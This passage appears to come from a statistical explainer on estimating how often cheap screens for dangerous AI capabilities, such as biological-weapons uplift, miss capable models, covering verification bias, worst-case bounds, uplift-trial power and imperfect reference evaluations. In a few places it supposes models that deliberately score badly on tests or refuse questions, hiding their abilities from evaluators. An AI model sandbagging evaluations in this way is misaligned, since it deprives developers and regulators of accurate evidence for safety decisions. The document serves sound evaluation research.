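| 0.4 | 15% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 92% |
| 0 (only flagged models) | 0% | 100% |

In the example with twelve generations, the developer verified five of the eight flagged generations and one of the four unflagged ones. If capable models were as likely to be verified as others in their group, *r* was 0.25/0.625, or 0.4, which raises the bound from 53% to 74%.

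### The Begg-Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. It uses the verified cases in each group to estimate how many unverified cases have the condition, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes in a study of prostate screening. For AI screens, the steps are:

1. Among verified flagged models, calculate the share that the deep evaluation found capable, *s*₁. Multiply it by the number of flagged models, *N*₁.
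2. Do the same for unflagged models, using their share *s*₀ and number *N*₀.
3. Divide the estimated number of missed models by the estimated number of capable ones:

corrected false-negative rate = *N*₀*s*₀ / (*N*₁*s*₁ + *N*₀*s*₀).

In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a breast cancer test, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%, and so raised the estimated false-negative rate from 3% to 14%.

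An equivalent calculation weights each verified case by one divided by its chance of being verified. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) compares this and other methods. In the example with twelve generations, each verified flagged generation would count as 1.6 generations, and the one verified unflagged generation as four. If the developer had verified no unflagged generations, the calculation would require dividing by zero.

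The correction assumes that, among models with the same screen result, whether a model is verified is unrelated to whether it is capable. Statisticians call this *missing at random*. The developer can favour flagged models to any degree, provided it verifies some unflagged ones and doesn't select within either group for reasons related to capability. If it also uses other recorded facts to choose models, such as scores on several tests, the analyst can apply the correction separately to each group of models with the same combination of facts. The prostate study discusses a version for three screening tests. But three pass-or-fail tests have eight possible combinations of results, so dividing twelve generations among them would leave many combinations with no verified model.

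Small samples make the corrected rate unreliable even when the assumption holds. In the twelve-generation example, four of the five verified flagged generations proved capable in the deep evaluation, so the corrected estimate is 6.4 capable generations among the eight flagged. The only verified unflagged generation did not prove capable, so the corrected estimate is no misses among the four unflagged. The corrected rate is therefore 0%, the same as the uncorrected one. If that one unflagged generation had proved capable, all four would have counted as capable in the correction, and the corrected rate would have been 4/10.4, or 38%, compared with an uncorrected rate of 1/5, or 20%.

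One deep evaluation of one unflagged model thus decides between 0% and 38%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness with much more data. In their example, changing the number of cancers found among the 40 people with normal scans changes the corrected rate as follows:

| Cancers found among 40 people with normal scans | Corrected false-negative rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 13% |
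| 0 | 0% |

Cronin and Vickers also examined a published study of a test for human papillomavirus, in which 122 of 435 participants had the follow-up examination. The study reported 100% sensitivity after correction, but it contained no false negatives. They calculated that a single false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%. The correction worked much better for a heart scan with 32 observed false negatives. Changing that number to 25 or 40 left the estimated sensitivity between 62% and 68%. AI developers are unlikely to have 32 confirmed misses for any screen they still use.

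### Worst-case bounds

With so few verified models, it's useful to bound the rate without assuming anything about the unverified ones. The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind in 1990. For a yes-or-no outcome, the lower bound comes from filling in all the missing values in the way that gives the lowest answer, and the upper bound from filling them in the way that gives the highest. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) derives the bounds for a different problem, the effect of a treatment when researchers never see what would have happened without it.

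Suppose the deep evaluation has found *a* flagged and *c* unflagged models capable. Let *v* be the unknown number of capable models among the unverified flagged ones, and *u* the number among the unverified unflagged ones. The false-negative rate among all the models is

(*c* + *u*) / (*a* + *c* + *u* + *v*).

This rate increases with *u*, because every capable unflagged model is another miss. It decreases with *v* if there are any misses, because every capable flagged model is another correct flag. The rate is therefore lowest when *u* is zero and *v* is as high as possible, and highest when *v* is zero and *u* is as high as possible.

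In the example, *a* is 4, *c* is 0, and three generations are unverified in each group. The lowest possible rate is therefore 0/7, or 0%, and the highest is 3/7, or 43%. Without the developer's one deep evaluation of an unflagged generation, all four unflagged generations might have been capable, and the highest possible rate would have been 4/8, or 50%. Verifying another unflagged generation and finding it below the threshold would lower the highest possible rate to 2/6, or 33%.

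The range also narrows under the weak assumption that the screen is no worse than chance for these twelve generations, meaning that the share of capable models is no higher among the unflagged than among the flagged. A screen that flagged eight of the twelve at random would miss a third of the capable models on average, so the rate can be at most one third. The assumption seems safe for most screens, but it would fail if strong models deliberately did badly on the test.

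These bounds apply only to the twelve generations, and a prediction about future models must also allow for chance. In the worst case, where the screen missed three of seven capable generations, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its long-run miss rate is 77%, again assuming independent results.

### Testing assumptions about the unverified models

A range from 0% to 43% is justified but not very helpful to someone deciding whether to trust a screen. A *sensitivity analysis* makes explicit assumptions about the missing information and shows how much the answer depends on them. (The name is unrelated to a screen's sensitivity.) *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) combines the two approaches for medical tests, first calculating bounds and then recalculating them under different assumptions.

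Four of the five verified flagged generations were capable, which suggests a probability of 0.8 for each unverified one. The three unverified flagged generations then add an expected 2.4 capable ones to the four already found, making 6.4. There is almost no evidence about the unverified unflagged generations. If each has a 0.1 probability of being capable, the expected number of misses is 0.3 and the rate is 0.3/6.7, or about 4.5%. If the probability is 0.3, the expected number is 0.9 and the rate is 0.9/7.3, or about 12%.

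| Chance that each unverified unflagged generation is capable | Rate if unverified flagged ones have a 0.5 chance | 0.8 chance | Certain to be capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| 1 | 35% | 32% | 30% |

The estimate depends largely on the assumption about unflagged generations and very little on the one about flagged generations. Another deep evaluation of an unflagged model would therefore usually improve the estimate more than another one of a flagged model.

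For the false-negative rate to stay below 10%, if flagged generations have a 0.8 chance of being capable, each unverified unflagged generation must have less than a 24% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has reason to reject a claim that the screen misses fewer than one in ten capable generations. The single verified unflagged generation gives weak support for any figure. With a uniform prior, one result below the threshold leaves a one-in-three chance that another unflagged generation is capable, which implies a false-negative rate of about 14%.

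The 4.5% rate comes from dividing expected counts, and the developer could also never observe it. If the developer verified all twelve generations, it would find either no misses or a rate of at least 12.5% (1/8). If each of the three unverified, unflagged generations independently has a 0.1 probability of being a miss, there is a 73% chance that the screen missed none of them. If that probability is 0.3, the chance is 34%.

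### Worry, publication and saturation

Developers sometimes verify a model because something other than its score worries them. For example, an engineer may have seen it solve an unexpectedly hard problem. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that in medicine, the share of diseased patients among those verified with a given test result is unbiased if doctors refer patients using only that result, but not if they also use other information about the patients.

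Suppose a screen flags 20 models, of which 16 are capable, and leaves another 20 unflagged. The developer verifies the four unflagged models that worry it most and finds one capable. The Begg-Greenes correction would apply that one-in-four rate to all 20 unflagged models, giving an estimated five misses and a false-negative rate of 24%. But if none of the other 16 unflagged models is capable, the screen missed only one of 17 capable models, or 6%. Verifying the most worrying models can therefore inflate the estimated false-negative rate.

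The estimated miss rate can also be too low. When choosing models for deep evaluation, staff who learned from the screen what to worry about may overlook the abilities it misses. A developer might also pick an unflagged model because it expects a reassuring result. An analyst needs to know why the developer chose each model, and a system card may not give the reason.

Publication is another filter, because developers decide which results to publish and in how much detail. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic's new transparency measures still rely largely on self-reporting. They also relay the company's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. A developer with that incentive might leave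 a miss unreported or report an ambiguous deep evaluation as negative. Outside researchers may have the opposite incentive, since finding a hidden capability makes a more striking paper than confirming that a model was correctly cleared.

Published documents may not contain a clear verdict even for a verified model. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold. As a precaution, it treats the model as capable, and it says it may spend less time on that question once safeguards are in place. This is reasonable for safety, but a model treated as capable only as a precaution should not count as a correct flag. If the developer in the example counted its three unverified flagged generations as capable, then without any new evidence its record would improve from 0/4 to 0/7 and the standard upper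 bound would fall from 53% to 35%.

A *saturated screen*, which every current model passes, is misleading in a different way. Its false-negative rate is 0%, but only because it flags every model, including those below the threshold, which could be done without running a test. Its false omission rate is 0/0, which is undefined, because it leaves no models unflagged.

Biology screens may have come close to this point. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so those tests no longer gave it a strong argument that a model's risks were low. Passing them was not strong evidence of high risk either. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 commentary on LessWrong, argues that assessments for the higher thresholds have come to rely less on formal tests and more on judgement because models keep saturating the tests.

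Saturation can distort a miss rate calculated from several years of results. Suppose a screen missed one of the first four capable models, then became saturated and flagged the next twelve. The combined miss rate is 1/16, or 6%, compared with 25% before saturation. If the developer now raises the cutoff so that the screen separates models again, the twelve later flags are no evidence of how often the new cutoff will miss a capable model. The analyst should therefore report results from the saturated period separately.

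A developer also can't use a saturated screen to choose which models to verify, so it has to use another criterion. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both scored above Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability on a virology test, but Anthropic didn't have experts red-team either model because it judged both to be behind the frontier. Anthropic also noted that stronger models are available by the time laboratory studies finish, so the models with the best deep evaluation results tend to be old.

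### When it makes sense to skip weaker models

Anthropic skips deep evaluation of weaker models on the grounds that the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This argument is sound in two situations. The first is when the new model will get the same safeguards whatever the deep evaluation finds. For example, Anthropic already treated Opus 5 as capable of helping with known biological weapons, so a deep evaluation of that ability would probably not have led to stronger safeguards.

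The other is when a stronger model has had a reliable deep evaluation and was below the threshold. A weaker model must then be below it too, provided that it really is weaker at the dangerous task and that users can't get more out of it with better elicitation. This inference is safer when the models are further below the threshold. Suppose that cheap tests measure the difference in ability between two models with normally distributed errors and a standard error of one unit, and that there is no other information. If the stronger model is known to be two units below the threshold and the new model appears to be one unit weaker, the chance that the new model is capable is about 0.1%. If the stronger model is only half a unit below and the new one appears equal to it, the chance is 31%.

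Opus 5 was a weaker candidate than Sonnet 5, which had lower general performance, for skipping deep evaluation on novel biological weapons. Anthropic had judged the stronger Mythos 5 to be below that threshold, but the automated tests did not show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. That ranking depended on other observations, including the three protein-design runs, where Opus 5 repeatedly got stuck checking its own work. This is a plausible weakness, but an expert user might be able to steer the model away from it.

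The reasoning can also be circular, because a developer often learns that a model is weaker from the same cheap tests whose reliability is in question. If a screen underestimates a model's dangerous abilities, the developer skips the deep evaluation and nobody discovers the error. Using evidence from outside the screen, such as the protein-design runs, helps reduce this circularity but violates the assumption behind the Begg-Greenes correction.

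Skipping the deep evaluation of a weaker model can be the right decision for a release and still harm the estimate of the miss rate. Only an unflagged model can turn out to be a miss, and unflagged models are mostly the weaker ones. A developer that never evaluates them in depth may save a lot of expert time, but it can't use its record to argue that the screen rarely misses dangerous capabilities.

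## When the deep evaluation is itself wrong

The bounds calculated so far are based on the assumption that each deep evaluation is correct. Uplift trials and expert panels are sometimes wrong, and their errors can hide the screen's real misses or make it look as if the screen missed a capability that the model doesn't have.

### What a null result can rule out

An uplift trial has a null result when people with the model do not perform significantly better than people without it. The strength of this evidence against uplift depends on the trial's *statistical power*, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size.

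In Active Site's laboratory trial, which had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other, 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks. Suppose that a model would double this rate to 13.2%, and that a doubling is enough to count as capable. For a trial with 76 people per arm and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the normal approximation gives the power in three steps:

1. The difference between the two arms has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points.
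2. A significant result requires a difference of 1.645 standard errors, or about 8 points.
3. The true difference is only 6.6 points, so the observed difference exceeds 8 points just 39% of the time.

Active Site used Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small counts but also stricter, and this lowers the power to about 28%. For example, if five people succeed without the model, 13 have to succeed with it for the difference to be significant, but a doubling would produce only ten on average.

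The trial had much less statistical power than its organisers had expected. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. After seeing how few people succeeded, they estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to 12%.

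| True effect of the model | Success rate with the model | Power with 76 per arm | People per arm for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles success | 13.2% | 39% | about 440 |
| Triples success | 19.7% | 78% | about 140 |
| Multiplies success by five | 32.9% | 99% | about 47 |

*These figures use the normal approximation and a 6.6% success rate without the model.*

A null result from a trial with low power should change one's opinion only a little. Someone who sees a 50% chance that a model doubles the success rate and a 50% chance that it has no effect should lower the first probability to 39% after a null result from a trial with 39% power. If the trial had 95% power, the same result should lower it to 5%.

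Many trials are smaller. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and the studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) mentions earlier studies with eight to ten. If a trial has ten people per arm and nobody succeeds without the model, at least four must succeed with it for Fisher's test to give a significant result. If the model raised the true success rate from zero to 20%, this would happen only 12% of the time.

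Researchers disagree about how much statistical power matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so a trial should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that weak statistics can hide a real effect as well as suggest a false one, but sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. With a one-sided test at that level, the power to detect a doubling in the example would fall from 39% to 11%. The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommends describing how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for a yes-or-no effect.

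A trial used as the reference standard for a screen has to produce a definite result, even though description may well teach researchers more about how people use a model. That result is hard to use without some idea of how often such results are wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), recommends that reports on uplift studies make clear what the study had enough power to show.

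Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend *equivalence tests*, which support a claim of safety only if the data rule out effects above a limit set in advance. Active Site's 95% interval ran from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. This rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling, so the trial supports a claim of safety only if a doubling would not be dangerous.

### How a trial's errors carry into the miss rate

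Suppose that, of ten capable models, the screen misses two and the trial misses four. The screen's true false-negative rate is 20%, but an analyst who relies on the trial knows of only the six that the trial detected. The observed rate depends on how many of the screen's two misses are among those six.

| Screen's misses that the trial detects | Observed false-negative rate | Probability if errors are independent |
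|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0/6 = 0% | 13% |
| One | 1/6 = 17% | 53% |
| Both | 2/6 = 33% | 33% |

If the errors are independent, the trial's misses shrink the sample but don't bias the estimate, so the expected observed rate is still 20%. But if the trial also misses both models that the screen missed, the observed rate is zero.

In general, let *m* be the screen's true false-negative rate and *s* the trial's sensitivity. Let *c* be the share of capable models that both tests detect, minus the share they would both detect if their errors were independent. If the trial never calls an incapable model capable, then

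observed false-negative rate = *m* − *c*/*s*.

When the trial misses everything the screen misses, both tests detect 60% of the capable models, compared with 48% under independence. So *c* is 0.12, *c*/*s* is 0.2, and the observed rate is 0.2 − 0.2, or zero.

A larger sample would make this wrong estimate look more certain. With 100 capable models and the same overlap, the screen would miss 20, but the trial would show no misses among 60. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 4.9%, about a quarter of the true 20%.

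A trial can also give a false positive for an incapable model. Suppose it detects all ten capable models but also gives a positive result for three incapable ones that the screen correctly cleared. Those three look like misses, and the observed miss rate rises from 2/10 to 5/13, or 38%. False positives can come from chance, from testing many outcomes, or from training that gives only the AI group useful knowledge of the subject. They inflate the miss rate most when few models are capable, because even a small error rate among the many incapable ones can produce a large share of the positive results.

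*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a numerical example with both distortions. In it, a hypothetical new typhoid test truly detects 80% of cases. Blood culture, the usual reference, detects half of all cases but gives no false positives.

| Reference standard | Apparent sensitivity of the new test | Apparent false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
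| Blood culture, independent errors | 80% | 20% |
| Blood culture, correlated errors | 96% | 4% |
| A test that also gives false positives, independent errors | 51% | 49% |

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same general pattern, in which independent errors in the reference usually make a test look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. Correlated errors are more dangerous for a safety screen.

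### Why both tests may miss the same models

Weak elicitation is probably the most important shared cause, since it can both lower a model's score on the screen and leave trial participants with little help from it. Researchers can test for weak elicitation directly by planting an ability in a model or by retesting the model with better methods.

Trial participants add their own elicitation problems. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people with experience of such studies, and many said that participants used AI less than the researchers expected. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, though most of the work was practical. More use alone might not have helped, because heavier users did not do better at the one task where the researchers could check this. The researchers still warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

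Refusals can have the same effect. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may fail the screen and hinder the trial's participants, even though a determined user might get around its safeguards. Developers can avoid this by testing a version without the safeguards, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not made generally available.

That evaluation had another possible source of shared error. Red teaming and uplift trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model, which it chose partly for its automated scores. It also used those scores to argue that the earlier version was comparable to the final one. If the automated tests missed an important gain between the two versions, the experts would have missed it too, because they were examining the weaker version.

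A limited computing budget can also hide an ability. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, estimates that human participants in an automated biology test had two to ten times the model's resources. If a model needs a lot of computation to show an ability, experts who use it in ordinary conversation may also miss that ability.

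The tests' errors can be correlated even when neither test has a flaw of this kind, because some capable models are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of the capable models are barely above the threshold and half are far above it, and that the errors are independent within each half.

| | Missed by the screen | Missed by the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above the threshold | 35% | 70% |
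| Far above the threshold | 5% | 10% |
| All capable models | 20% | 40% |

The trial mostly detects models far above the threshold, which the screen also detects easily. Among the models the trial detects, the screen's false-negative rate is 12.5%, not 20%. An analyst should therefore expect some correlation between the two tests' errors by default.

Some errors in trials have little to do with the screen. For example, participants may drop out, or people in the internet group may secretly use AI. These errors are less of a problem for the estimate because they are about as likely to affect a model the screen flagged as one it missed.

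### Expert ratings as the reference standard

When an uplift trial is missing or small, the verdict often depends on expert ratings. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts rated how much the model would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

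Anthropic treated a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model could help with known weapons. For novel weapons, it looked for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them. Under these rules, the same ratings were a positive sign for one threshold and a negative sign for the other.

Panel size matters a great deal under such a rule. Suppose a model is capable and each expert independently has a 40% chance of giving it a 4. A panel of twelve would reach the cutoff 77% of the time, but a panel of three would have to be unanimous, which would happen 6% of the time. Only two of the experts who tested Mythos Preview specialised in chemical weapons, so even if both had given a 4, their ratings alone could not have met the rule. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below the threshold for novel weapons, but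 noted that the evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons.

Experts can disagree even when they look at the same material. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score how well models resisted manipulation and how usable their harmful answers were. The *intraclass correlations*, which measure agreement between raters' scores and equal 1 when it is perfect, were high at 0.91 and 0.85. Agreement on verdicts was lower, at 0.71 and 0.68 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One expert was consistently stricter than the others, which hardly affects how models rank but can move a model across a cutoff. These experts scored the same recorded answers, whereas in red teaming each expert asks different questions, so agreement could well be lower.

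Adding experts reduces the effect of random disagreement on the average rating, but not the effect of mistakes they share. Suppose a model's correct rating is half a point above the cutoff, and individual ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of one point. One expert would rate the model below the cutoff 31% of the time, and the average of twelve independent ratings would fall below it 4% of the time. But if poor prompting lowers everyone's rating by half a point, the average will fall below the cutoff half the time, however many experts are on the panel.

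Experts can also rate a model too highly. Several who tested Mythos Preview found it most helpful in the areas they knew least about, and one cautioned that this might be partly because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

The choice of criterion can matter more than the disagreement between raters. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report an Amazon study in which 527 people with limited training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI gave each plan four to six ratings. An adjudicator stepped in when two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale.

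Under one criterion, experts had to judge the model's instruction to be at expert level in at least 10% of cases. The model met it in all four domains, with shares from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. With a cutoff of 30%, it would have met it only in chemistry and the radiological domain. The main criterion, material uplift, was much stricter. It required a large enough and statistically significant improvement both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Significance was tested with a *Bonferroni correction*, which demands stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons. The model met this criterion only in the radiological domain. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks.

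If a screen flagged this model only in the radiological domain, its miss rate would depend on the standard used to define a capable case. With the same model and screen, there would be no misses in one capable case under the material uplift standard, but three misses in four under the expert-level instruction standard.

The result of Anthropic's small virology trial also depended on the rule for calling it positive. Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols for recovering a virus than those with only the internet, but their protocols still averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability was fewer than 1.8. The result was negative under that rule, which required a nearly workable protocol, but would have been positive if any significant improvement were enough. Requiring a nearly workable protocol seems closer to the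 danger the policy is about.

### Treating true capability as unknown

When no test is accurate enough to count as the truth, statisticians can treat the truth as *latent*, or unobserved, and estimate the error rates of all the tests together. These *latent class models* are common in veterinary medicine. Researchers have also used them for COVID-19 tests and in mental health, where *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* notes that accepted diagnostic standards are often lacking.

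Let *p* be the share of models that are capable, *s*₁ and *s*₂ the sensitivities of the screen and the deep evaluation, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ their false-positive rates. If the tests' errors are independent, the probability that both give a positive result is

*p* *s*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *p*) *f*₁*f*₂.

Similar formulas apply to the other three combinations of results. The analyst looks for values of the five unknowns that fit the four observed counts. But the counts must add up to the total number of models, so only three are free to vary, which is too few to determine five unknowns.

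For example, suppose that out of 100 models, 40 test positive on both the screen and the deep evaluation, 10 on only the screen, 10 on only the deep evaluation, and 40 on neither. At least three explanations fit these counts exactly, and in each of them 50 models are capable.

| Explanation | Screen's false-negative rate | Deep evaluation's false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| The deep evaluation is always right | 20% | 0% |
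| The screen is always right | 0% | 20% |
| Both are equally accurate | 11% | 11% |

In 1980, Hui and Walter solved this problem by adding a second population with a different share of positive cases. If each test is equally accurate in both populations, the second population adds three free counts but only one unknown, its share of capable models. That gives six counts for six unknowns. In the example, suppose that 10 of another 100 models are capable. If the deep evaluation is always right, it will find 10 capable models and the screen will flag 26. If the screen is always right, it will flag 10 and the deep evaluation will find 26.

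A third test can replace the second population. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, a study with *R* tests needs at least *R*/(2^(*R* − 1) − 1) populations, which is two populations for two tests and one for three. A developer that gave every model a screen, expert red teaming and an uplift trial could use just one population if the errors of all three were independent.

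In 1995, Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal instead used priors to supply the missing information. In the first example, the estimate will be close to 20% if the analyst strongly trusts the deep evaluation, and close to 0% if the analyst strongly trusts the screen. Collecting more models in the same proportions would not settle the disagreement, because the counts fit both explanations equally well.

For AI models, the assumption of independent errors is the hardest to defend. Suppose that 60 of 100 models are capable, the screen detects 48 of them, and the trial detects 36 of those 48 and no others. Neither test gives false positives. Both tests are then positive for 36 models, only the screen for 12, and neither for 52. A latent class analysis that assumes independence can fit these counts perfectly with 48 capable models and a screen that misses none, because the 12 capable models that both tests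 missed have the same results as incapable ones. Adding a second population would not reveal the mistake if both tests missed the same kinds of capable models there too.

Medical researchers sometimes add terms for correlated errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does so because two of its tests measure the same biological process. With two tests, this adds two unknowns, one for positive cases and one for negative cases. At least three populations are then needed, because two provide only six counts for eight unknowns, while three provide nine counts for nine unknowns. Ignoring the correlation is risky. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every method of correcting for an imperfect reference performed poorly when the errors were correlated.

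The assumption that the tests are equally accurate in both populations is also doubtful. Older and newer models are a natural choice for the two populations because newer models are more likely to be capable. But newer capable models may also be further above the threshold, which makes them easier to detect. In the earlier example, the screen misses 35% of barely capable models and 5% of those far above the threshold, so its accuracy would differ greatly between the two populations. If the models are split by developer or risk domain instead, the tests themselves usually differ.

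Even if these assumptions held, there are too few paired evaluations to fit such a model. The developer with twelve model generations has only six paired evaluations, and only one of those is unflagged. The developer would do better to choose plausible values for the shared errors and show how they change the bound.

The formula for selective verification also applies here. Let *r* be the chance that the trial detects a capable model the screen missed, divided by the chance that it detects one the screen flagged. For the mixture of barely capable and far more capable models, *r* is 0.57, which raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 53% to 66% when four capable models are found and none were missed. The developer was also only 0.4 times as likely to verify unflagged models as flagged ones. If the two effects are independent, multiplying them gives an *r* of 0.23 and raises the bound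 to 83%.

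## Using scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts

Four correct flags without a miss give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 53% on the false-negative rate, which rises to 83% after allowing for selective verification and errors in the trial. Both bounds are too high to be much use to a developer. But most screens and deep evaluations produce numbers before anyone turns them into verdicts. A screen gives a score, an expert panel gives ratings, and an uplift trial gives an effect size. An analyst can learn more from the same few models by using these numbers instead of the verdicts.

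### What a verdict throws away

A pass-or-fail verdict leaves out how far the score was from the cutoff. Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview had a negative verdict because the protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the benchmark was fewer than 1.8. An average of 1.9 or 12 would have led to the same verdict, although 1.9 is much closer to the benchmark. Screen verdicts have the same problem. If four capable models reach a screen's cutoff, they count as four correct flags whether they barely reach it or clear it by 30 points. But four bare passes are a much stronger warning that the next capable model may score below the cutoff.

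Another drawback of verdicts is that models that turn out not to be capable don't help to estimate the false-negative rate. In the example with twelve generations, only four of the six paired evaluations helped. With scores, all six help, because each one shows how closely the screen's score follows the deep evaluation's.

If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8 and both cutoffs are at the median, an analyst with only verdicts would need about 4.5 times as many models to estimate the false-negative rate as precisely as one with the scores. This assumes a large sample and scores that follow a *bivariate normal distribution*, in which each measure has a bell-shaped distribution and the two are related by a straight line with random scatter around it.

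### From a correlation to a false-negative rate

Let *X* be a model's screen score and *Y* its deep evaluation result, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *ρ* be their correlation. For a screen cutoff *c* and a capability threshold *t*,

false-negative rate = P(*X* < *c*, given that *Y* ≥ *t*).

Once the analyst has estimated the joint distribution, this formula gives the rate for any pair of cutoffs. A developer that raises its cutoff can therefore recalculate the rate, as long as the test itself hasn't changed.

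The calculation is simplest when both cutoffs are at the median, so that half of all models are capable and the screen flags half:

1. Write *Y* as *ρX* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *Z*, where *Z* is random scatter unrelated to *X*.
2. Plot each model as a point (*X*, *Z*). The cloud of points is equally dense in every direction from the centre, so the share of models in any wedge is its angle divided by 2π.
3. Missed models have *X* below 0 and *Y* above 0. They fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 − arcsin(*ρ*).
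4. Divide by 2π to get the share of all models that are missed, then by 1/2, the share that are capable.

The result is

false-negative rate = 1/2 − arcsin(*ρ*)/π.

| Correlation | False-negative rate with both cutoffs at the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the screen misses one capable model in five, even though that correlation would look impressive in a system card. The developer can reduce the misses by lowering the screen's cutoff, but this produces more false alarms. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.8 and the capability threshold at the median.

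| Screen cutoff | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation above the median | 44% | 6% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Half a standard deviation below | 6% | 44% |
| One standard deviation below | 1% | 69% |

The miss rate also depends on how rare capable models are. If the cutoff and the capability threshold are both one standard deviation above the mean, 16% of models are capable and the screen flags 16%. With the same correlation of 0.8, the screen misses 38% of the capable models, because more of them are close to the threshold.

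### The uncertainty with six pairs

These rates are calculated as if the correlation were known, but a developer has to estimate it. The uncertainty in that estimate is usually calculated with Fisher's transformation, which converts an observed correlation *r* into *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. The standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* pairs. For a correlation of 0.8 from six pairs, *z* is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.58. The 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.03 to 2.23, which corresponds to correlations from −0.03 to 0.98.

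| Pairs | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 | False-negative rate, both cutoffs at the median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 | 7% to 51% |
| 12 | 0.42 to 0.94 | 11% to 36% |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 13% to 31% |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 16% to 27% |

With six pairs, the screen could be very good or no better than a coin toss. This range is only slightly narrower than the 0% to 60% that the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives when the screen misses none of four capable models, and calculating it requires an extra assumption about the shape of the distribution.

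That assumption is least reliable for the failures that matter most. Suppose that 95% of capable models follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, but the other 5% score near zero because they refuse the questions or deliberately do badly. The false-negative rate is then about 15% instead of 10%. A sample of six capable models would include none of these exceptions 74% of the time, and an evaluator could not detect the problem from the scores in that sample. A normal distribution also stops fitting as a screen becomes saturated, because strong models bunch near the maximum score.

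### Predicting the result for one model

A committee with an unflagged model in front of it may care less about the long-run rate than about what a deep evaluation of this model would find. It can fit a straight line to the existing pairs and calculate a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the new model's result 95% of the time. For a model with score *x*, the interval extends on either side of the line by

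*t* × *s* × √[1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/*S*].

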